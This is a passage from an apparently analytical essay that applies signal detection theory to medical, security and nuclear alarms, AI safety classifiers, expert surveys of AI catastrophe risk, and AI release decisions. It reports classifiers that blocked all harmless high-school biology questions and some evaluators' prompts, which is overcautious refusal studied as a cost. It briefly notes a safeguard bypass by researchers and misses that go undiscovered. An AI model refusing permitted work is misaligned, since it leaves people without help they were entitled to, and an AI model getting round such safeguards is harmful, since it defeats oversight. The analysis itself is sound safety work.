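Treating the two errors as equally bad is a poor assumption for donated blood, though. Manufacturers originally chose the cutoffs for screening donations, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood and a miss can infect a patient. A threshold of 1.2 is right for low-risk donors if a miss is about 2,800 times as bad as a false alarm, which may be reasonable. The cutoffs became harder to defend when doctors began using them to diagnose people, because a false alarm then meant further tests and worry for someone healthy. One drug company turned down software that would have let doctors work out a suitable threshold for each situation.

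Physicians might not have agreed on a threshold anyway. In a survey of medical directors of AIDS counselling centres, 43% would advise a patient against pregnancy once the probability of infection passed 15%, while another 30% would wait until it reached 95%. Treated as action probabilities, 15% and 95% imply cost ratios of about 5.7 and 0.05, which differ by a factor of more than 100.

Aircraft inspectors disagreed even more. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked 121 technicians to find the cracked ones with ultrasound and 133 to find them with eddy currents, which are electrical currents that a crack disturbs. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. A missed crack can kill a planeload of passengers, which favours a low threshold, but cracks are so rare that a low threshold would ground many sound planes. Swets and colleagues found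 a few tentative discussions of this problem in the engineering literature and no case of anyone using a reasoned threshold. Without a base rate and a cost ratio, nobody can say which technicians were closest to the best threshold, but their false-alarm rates varied so widely that most of them must have been far from it.

Accuracy also varied widely, with an average area under the ROC curve of about 0.95 at the best bases and 0.55 at the worst. If the evidence follows two bell curves with the same spread, those areas correspond to a d′ of 2.3 and 0.2. At the worst bases, the technicians could hardly tell cracked metal from sound metal, so a better threshold would have helped little.

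### Alarms on computer networks

Computer break-ins are much rarer, relative to the number of events a detector examines, than HIV is among clinic visitors. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that produces a million log records a day. Two attacks a day, each affecting 10 records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. The share of alarms that are real then depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

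| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Axelsson wanted at least half the alarms to be real, and thought even that might not be enough. Studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device that was wrong half the time. No one had yet run such experiments with computer security staff.

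A hit rate of 70% with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, which gives an alarm a likelihood ratio of 70,000, is very demanding. With two bell curves of equal spread, achieving those rates would take a d′ of about 4.8. Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, say that d′ is usually 1 to 2 for common diagnostic tests and rarely 3 or more.

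Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than required, so between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be real. A few came close to the requirement, including one tested mostly on records from working systems. But in the largest trial, which used simulated traffic, hit rates fell sharply for attacks the detectors hadn't seen before.

Judged by expected cost alone, checking every alarm can be worthwhile even when fewer than half are real. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms and 2 real ones each day. Checking them all is worthwhile if missing an attack is more than 50 times as bad as a needless check, as it surely is for many networks. Axelsson objects that with so many false alarms, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

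False alarms seem to have remained common. In 2022 Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security operations centre workers and interviewed 21. The workers reported high rates of false alarms but attributed most of them to legitimate activity that matched the detector's rule. These are impressions rather than measured error rates, but they suggest that what counts as a false alarm depends on whether the detector is meant to find attacks or anything that looks like one.

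### When operators stop responding

Pilots have the same problem with cockpit warnings. According to Swets and colleagues, officials have asked whether one true alarm in 20 is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Yet buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly required a high hit rate but set no limit on false alarms.

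In 1995 the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues reported that about 90% of participants in their laboratory research matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If 20% of alarms are true, someone who does this will ignore 80% of all alarms, including 80% of the true ones.

Let ρ be the share of alarms that operators act on. The effective hit rate is then ρ·H and the effective false-alarm rate is ρ·F. If ρ were fixed, the best threshold would stay the same, because the benefits and losses from acting would shrink in proportion. But ρ falls as false alarms become more common, so each extra false alarm does further harm by making operators less likely to act on all the other alarms.

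The earlier normal example, with d′ = 2, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and L = 100, shows how much this can matter. Suppose operators act on a share of alarms equal to the share that are correct, and each false alarm costs 1. The savings below are per million cases, compared with having no detector.

| | Cutoff 2.15 | Cutoff 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 16,200 | 800 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 2.7% | 14% |
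| Dangerous cases flagged | 440 | 115 |
| Dangerous cases acted on | 12 | 17 |
| Saving if operators act on every alarm | 28,300 | 10,800 |
| Saving if operators match the share correct | 770 | 1,550 |

A cutoff of 2.15 is best for operators who act on every alarm. Some operators instead act on a share of alarms equal to the share that are correct. For them, the best cutoff is about 3.2, which raises the likelihood-ratio threshold from 10 to about 80. The detector then flags only a quarter as many dangerous cases, but these operators stop more dangerous cases in total.

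Even with the best cutoff, fatigue eliminates about 95% of the possible saving, so preventing fatigue helps far more than adjusting the cutoff to allow for it. One way to prevent it is to run a second automatic test on flagged cases before any alarm reaches a person. Professionals who know that a miss could be disastrous may respond to alarms more often than participants in an experiment, in which case the best cutoff would lie between 2.15 and 3.2.

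Each additional false alarm can also do more harm than the last. Swets and colleagues note that one plane circling a busy airport after a wind-shear alarm can strain air traffic control for several hours. A second plane would presumably add more strain than the first. In such cases L falls as alarms multiply, which is another reason to set a stricter threshold.

### AI classifiers on live traffic

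AI developers can avoid tiring human operators by automating the response to a flag. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. In early data from real use, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

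A false alarm does less harm when the system routes the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. This raises L and justifies a lower threshold. As an invented example, suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is malicious and that the classifiers catch 95% of those. If they flag 5% of all sessions, they interrupt about 525 harmless sessions for each malicious one they catch. If a weaker answer costs a harmless user $1 on average, the classifiers are worth having if catching a malicious session prevents more than $525 of harm.

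Anthropic's earlier classifiers interrupted far fewer people. In a 2025 paper, the company reported that one set would raise refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and a 2026 paper reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for an improved version. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* connects the stricter approach to Fable 5's hacking ability. The classifiers also cover more subjects than before. In biology, Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of weapons-related questions.

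Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. The expected-cost rule supports this when L is large. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It again chose a wider margin for the later Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking, which raises the cost of a miss. Both changes are in the direction the rule requires, but outsiders can't tell whether the margin is the right size without a published cost ratio and base rate.

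The average of under 5% also hides large differences between users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic. A biology student could therefore have found the model nearly useless for coursework while most programmers noticed nothing.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology but only 11 of 15 in virology, which is closer to the danger they are meant to prevent. They blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their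 test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

These figures measure different things, and only some come from real use:

| Measure | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in refusals, 2025 classifiers | 0.38 percentage points | Live traffic |
| Refusals, improved classifiers, 2026 | 0.05% | Live traffic |
| Fable 5 sessions with any fallback | Under 5% | Live traffic |
| Exam questions blocked | 36% | Outside test set |
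| Attempts at one known bypass that a new classifier blocked | Over 99% | Company testing |
| Change in biology fallbacks after retuning | About −85% | Company testing |

The 36% figure is high partly because five of the eight subjects in the test were in science, medicine or computer security. Also, a rate per session is not directly comparable with a rate per question.

### What happened when the company retuned

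Anthropic trained the new classifier in the table to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get round Fable 5's safeguards. After learning that the researchers had done this, the US government imposed export controls on the model three days after its launch, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until 1 July. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine coding.

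Anthropic says weaker models could find the same software flaws, which would mean the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. If so, blocking that kind of request prevents little harm, and society's cost ratio for it is small. The company's own cost ratio was much larger, because a nearly harmless miss had contributed to almost three weeks without its best public model. A developer in that position has a reason to set a lower threshold than the harm to the public would justify.

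In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. In the same document, the company told programmers to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers, partly because it had decided to let Fable 5.1 search for software flaws. That part of the reduction came from changing what to block, not from better detection.

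A classifier may flag fewer requests because it has become more accurate or because its threshold has been raised. Anthropic says the biology classifier became better at separating harmless requests from risky ones and still generally catches the risky ones. Outsiders would need the miss rate before and after the change to confirm this. The announcements give percentages for the reduction in flags but not for misses.

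### When acting on a false alarm is the disaster

Nuclear early-warning systems need the opposite kind of threshold. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live American warning system, and computers at several command centres showed the same large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Because an attack was very unlikely to produce a warning of only five missiles, that warning had a much lower likelihood ratio than a warning of hundreds would have had. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting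 off clouds.

If a country launches its missiles on a false warning, it starts a nuclear war. If it waits through a real attack, it suffers terribly, but launching early would not have stopped the incoming warheads, and its submarines could still retaliate. A miss is therefore worse than a hit only by the harm that an early launch would have prevented. If this makes a false alarm 100 times as bad as a miss, L is 0.01, and a launch is justified only if the probability of attack exceeds 99%. Looking back 30 years later, Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50–50, far below that threshold.

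Suppose also that the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000. The likelihood-ratio threshold is then 10 million. A system that would certainly detect an attack and gave a false alarm once in 10,000 nights would have a ratio of 10,000, so its alarm would raise the probability of attack to 9%. Alarms from two such systems could justify a launch if their errors were independent. In 1979, several command centres showed the same false attack, but they were repeating one error, so their agreement added almost no evidence.

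Less drastic responses need far less evidence. The 1979 warning led American fighter aircraft to take off, which would do little harm if the alarm was false. A developer can pause an AI system for an hour on evidence that would not justify shutting it down for good, if the pause itself does no great harm.

### Misses that nobody sees

No country has suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so no one knows from experience how often these systems would detect one. Other detectors face real threats more often, but their operators may still learn about very few of the misses.

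A false alarm usually annoys someone who can complain. But a user who gets harmful help from an AI model has no reason to report it, and the harm may occur months later or never come to light. If H is the true hit rate and u is the share of misses that someone eventually discovers, the hit rate calculated from known cases is

apparent hit rate = H / [H + u·(1 − H)]

A filter appears to work better when people look less for the malicious requests it misses. If a filter catches half of all malicious requests and people discover only a tenth of the misses, it will appear to catch 91%.

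Medicine has a similar problem. Swets and colleagues explain that surgeons mostly examine tissue from patients whose scans looked suspicious. For the others, doctors often have to wait years to see whether symptoms develop. The cancers that surgeons confirm are likely to be the ones that show up clearly on a scan, so a hit rate based on them will be too high.

Users can't report false alarms either if the safeguard is hidden. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard against helping people develop rival frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that, after criticism, Anthropic apologised, made the safeguard visible and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

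Searching harder reveals more misses. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, which lets it search for attacks spread over many requests. It later allowed some business customers to use Fable 5.1 without this storage, which protects their privacy but leaves Anthropic less traffic to search.

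The random check of passed cases suggested earlier would need a huge sample. If 1 request in 10,000 is malicious and the filter catches half of the malicious ones, about 1 in 20,000 of the requests that pass is malicious. Reviewers would have to check about 60,000 passed requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one malicious request, assuming they recognise it.

Airport security could supply such a sample. The US Transportation Security Administration gives passengers risk scores and offers some of them a quicker check. Scurich and colleagues had no data on how well the scores separate risky passengers from safe ones. But the agency chooses partly at random, so that an attacker can't rely on a good score to get the quicker check, and some passengers with good scores go through the standard one. The results of those standard checks are evidence of what the quicker check would have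 missed.

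## What experts believe about the prior

Since a prior can't come from counting past AI catastrophes, it usually comes from asking AI researchers or forecasters with good records. Their answers range from far below 1% to well above 50%, partly because they disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

### Surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include people in industry and academia. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two) the same questions about large-scale harm from AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarizes the answers.

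The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

Experts also estimated the chance of a much more severe outcome, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, without respondent counts.

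Combining the 2% and the 10% into a single prior requires a probability for each scenario. An earlier round of the panel, in 2025, did not supply one for the rapid scenario. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that this scenario best matched reality. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected its wording after critics pointed out that someone who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose the scenario gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that all of them will.

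Another large study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about a shorter horizon. It used the Delphi method, in which people revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continued. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least 85%, but if they all had the same cause, it could be as low as 10%. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the number of risks above 10% fell to five with pragmatic safeguards.

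That study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the toll in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, and the financial threshold is lower still. Even if AI progresses slowly, the institute's median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 alone, nearly half the threshold.

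In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in reducing existential risks, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

AI researchers in general give lower figures. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. Grace repeated the survey in 2024, but *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the method, listed those results as still to come.

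### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They explained their reasoning and could earn money by persuading others. The median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

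Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Part of the disagreement may not be about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks.

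A later project tried harder to find the source of the dispute. Its research director, Ezra Karger, thought that the 22 participants largely understood one another's arguments by the end, after each had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

 

The concerned participants' initial median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was near 25% and the sceptics' was near 0.1%, and the two groups barely converged. Learning the answer to the most informative question that could be resolved by 2030 would, in expectation, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Yet both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about timing, since over the next 1,000 years the concerned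 group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes and the sceptics gave 30%.

### What has changed since 2022

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

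A reader who started with equal confidence in the two groups and updated on that result alone would give the experts 79% of the weight. The weighted average of the two groups' extinction estimates would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%. But the experts were further off on the price of green hydrogen, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all resolved questions. Accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk, so the record so far gives little reason to prefer either group's prior.

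The 2026 answers came before OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results in October. Some researchers gave much higher estimates that autumn. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% for human extinction, with no date attached. It also cites a reported 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. These are two individuals' views under different assumptions.

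### From disagreement to thresholds

Suppose governments are deciding whether to ban the most capable AI, and everyone agrees on the costs of both errors. The likelihood-ratio threshold is 1/(L·O), where L is the ratio of those costs and O is the prior odds. Because everyone uses the same L, the ratio between two people's thresholds depends only on their prior odds.

| Prior | Prior odds | Threshold if L = 100 |
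|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.0038 | 2.6 |
| 3% (AI experts, 2022) | 0.031 | 0.32 |
| 25% (summit attendees, 2026) | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The first two thresholds differ by a factor of about 8. Someone with the superforecasters' prior would need evidence favouring danger by 2.6 to 1 before supporting the ban, while someone with the AI experts' prior would support it unless the evidence favoured safety by about 3 to 1. The summit attendees' threshold is 1/87 of the superforecasters'.

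That larger factor is rough. The summit question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and it did not mention AI, so it included every other cause. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction from any cause a 1% chance, and using that figure reduces the factor from 87 to 33. One summit attendee put extinction alone below 10%. If 10% were typical of the group, the factor would be 11. Changing the definition also changes L, since people may consider disempowerment less bad than extinction.

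Estimates vary far more within each group than the medians show. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal shows that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within about five years range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, so their thresholds differ by a factor of about 11 billion. The threshold also depends on which average is used. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to one version of the question was 16.2% and the median was 5%. A decision-maker who pools probabilities by averaging them should use the mean, which lowers the threshold by a factor of 3.7 compared with the median.

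### Who answers

People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend a summit about it, as the organizers of the February survey acknowledged. The same effect appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put a question adapted from the 2023 survey to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%, though differences in wording and date may explain some of the gap.

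The tournament had a milder version of the problem. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a leading threat. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part. Some refused because of the subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who read the questions and declined because many took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. Without assumptions about the people who did not reply, the survey shows only that the share of all those researchers who would answer 5% or more is between about 7.5% and 92.5%.

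Grace argues that a large bias is unlikely. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of people who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed activists did not produce that figure.

Grace's informal evidence suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents did not respond because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered zero and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which was still 5%. It would take a considerably larger bias to change the result.

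### How the question is put

Grace's team gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general and 10% when it was about humans' inability to control AI, even though the second outcome is a special case of the first and so cannot be more probable. If these medians are used as priors, the change in wording alone roughly halves the likelihood ratio needed to judge a system dangerous.

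A far larger effect appeared in a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. According to the full report, 912 college graduates asked for a percentage gave a median estimate of 5% for the probability of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

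With L = 1,000,000, an AI prior of 2% gives a threshold of about 0.00005, and a prior of 1 in 30 million gives a threshold of 30. The same people, with the same values, would require either overwhelming evidence of safety or substantial evidence of danger, depending on how someone phrased the question.

The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. The median of 1 in 15 million is suspiciously close to one of the examples. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among experts, who had already formed views, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible but needs to be tested on those groups.

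Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they too meant minute probabilities. Grace adds that nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are more reliable. These replies make it unlikely that 5% stood for a tiny probability, but they do not show that 5% is accurate, and Grace recommends treating such forecasts as rough estimates.

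AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that governments should not use these estimates. Grace answers that policy decisions are bets on the future whether or not anyone states the odds. A government that distrusts the survey figures can still use the flip-point prior to check whether its decision would be the same across the plausible range of priors.

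### From a century to one system

A forecast for 2100 covers every AI system that anyone will release by then, so it is not the base rate for the one under review. Connecting the two takes a model. Suppose developers release N systems that could cause a catastrophe, each with the same independent probability s of doing so. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then

P = 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

and solving for s gives

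s = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)

With N = 1,000 and L = 1,000,000, and with the test from the running example, the forecasts imply:

| Forecast for 2100 | Base rate per system | Independent passes needed for release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 1 in 263,000 | 1 |
| 3% | 1 in 33,000 | 2 |
| 25% | 1 in 3,500 | 3 |

The eightfold disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts survives the conversion, but it amounts to only one more independent pass.

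The assumptions matter more than the choice of survey, because the same forecast can imply base rates a thousand times apart. If only 10 of the systems are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a 3% forecast implies a base rate of about 1 in 330 for each of those 10. If all the systems share one flaw, so that either all of them are dangerous or none is, the base rate is 3% however many there are.

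Forecasters also allow for the precautions they expect people to take. Some of the institute's respondents thought smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. If reviewers stop 90% of dangerous systems, the base rate among systems awaiting review is ten times the rate among those released. Dropping the review because a forecast is low would remove one of the reasons for the low forecast.

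The prior also has to cover the same period as the system's use. In the 2026 survey, the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, between a twenty-fifth and a tenth of the figures for 2100. A reviewer judging a system that will be obsolete in two years should not include the risk from systems built in the 2080s. Some catastrophes may also happen without any single dangerous system, for instance if many systems that are safe separately interact badly.

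Smaller harms are easier to connect to a base rate. If 1,000 systems account for the experts' 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, each has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one. L is much lower for such an event than for extinction. The experts who expect such an event give it an even chance of happening by 2035, so accident records could begin to correct this prior within a decade.

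## What actual AI release decisions and proposed rules imply

When a developer restricts an AI system, outsiders can sometimes work out how it weighs the two errors. The expected-cost rule is to restrict a system when its probability of danger, p, is above 1/(1 + L). A developer who follows the rule and restricts a system at probability p must therefore have a cost ratio that satisfies

L ≥ (1 − p)/p

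Acting at a 1% probability of danger implies an L of at least 99, but it sets no upper limit, because a developer with an L of a million would have done the same. Releasing a system at a 0.1% probability of danger implies an L of at most 999. A developer who made both decisions, with the same costs at stake, therefore has an L between 99 and 999.

Inferring L from a decision requires the decision-maker's own probability. Suppose a developer privately puts the danger at 20% and restricts the system, which implies an L of at least 4. An outsider who thinks the danger is 0.1%, and assumes that the developer agrees, will conclude that L is at least 999. The outsider will then think the developer has extreme values, when the two actually disagree about how likely the danger is.

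L also depends on which two actions the developer was choosing between. Suppose that letting a dangerous model proceed is $1 billion worse than restricting it. If the restriction is filters that would cost $10 million if the model were safe, L is 100. If the restriction is withholding the model, which would cost $500 million if it were safe, L is 2, even though the developer cares equally about the harm.

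### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The safeguards included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of requests about biological weapons and, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons, but its policy required the safeguards for any model that it had not shown to be far enough below that level.

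The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without Claude, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic had worked out beforehand that the risk would stay acceptable if a model multiplied the score by 2.8 or less, and that a factor of 5 or more would add significant risk.

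Opus 4 multiplied the score by 2.53, which is inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged this too close to the limit to rule the danger out. The small size of the groups supports that judgement. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 percentage points for both averages. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. With a measured multiplier of 2.53, Anthropic would have needed more than 100 people in each group to show that the true multiplier was below 2.8.

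Other results for Opus 4 were also mixed. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would clear a model and one above 80% would be evidence of the dangerous capability. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Biosecurity experts who questioned the model found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the same tasks, too high to clear it on either, yet Anthropic released it under the baseline safeguards. Its smaller effect in the trial and the experts' milder findings evidently outweighed those scores.

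Anthropic chose among three levels of protection for Opus 4 and ruled out the need for the highest. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that the middle level would block some legitimate requests and use more computing power. But the company could remove the protections later if they proved unnecessary, and it wanted to practise using them before a model clearly needed them. That practice was valuable even if Opus 4 was safe, so it reduced the net harm of a false alarm and raised L. If the benefit of the practice fully offset the protections' drawbacks, a false alarm did no net harm, and any probability of danger above zero would have justified the protections.

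Anthropic didn't publish its probability that Opus 4 had the capability, or its estimates of the harm from a miss and the cost of a false alarm. Its L was at least 1 if it put the probability at 50%, and at least 99 if it put the probability at 1%. It also withheld some test thresholds and results because they were sensitive.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that tests like these are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It points out that nobody outside the company could tell where the uplift thresholds came from. With a control score of 25%, a fivefold increase would require a score of 125%. Some sceptics also argue that the real obstacles are hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment, which a written plan barely tests. Yet Epoch AI considers the precaution largely justified,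 because the tests could not rule the danger out. These conclusions are consistent, because when the likelihood-ratio threshold is well below 1, precaution is warranted even if the evidence weakly favours safety.

Others thought Anthropic was doing too little. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written as news of the launch came out, was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

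### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. It gave the model to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company restricted access largely because the model could, with little human help, find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them.

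One test measured whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, although most of its successes used the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a secure environment that was properly configured and up to date.

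These results make the model's hacking ability close to certain, so the decision implies almost nothing about Anthropic's cost ratio. If "dangerous" means able to carry out such attacks, and the probability of that was 95%, the lower bound on L is about 0.05. It was still uncertain how much damage attackers would do with general access and how much of it defenders could prevent by using the model first, and Anthropic published no figure for either. Its summary of catastrophic risks uses phrases such as "very low but not negligible" and covers biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking, which was the main reason for the restriction.

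Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company had dropped hacking from the policy that February without setting a threshold for it. When GPT-5.5 crossed a published threshold for hacking later in April, OpenAI released it with added safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Anthropic had a similar alternative, since it already planned to block the most dangerous requests in future public models. It did not publish a comparison of the expected harm from the two approaches.

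Outsiders disagreed about how dangerous the model was. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, predicted chaos if anyone with a credit card could use it, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* called it a national security risk that needed urgent action. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, described views ranging from one that the model could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage to one that small, open models could do similar things with the right setup. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a step up from earlier ones, but Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

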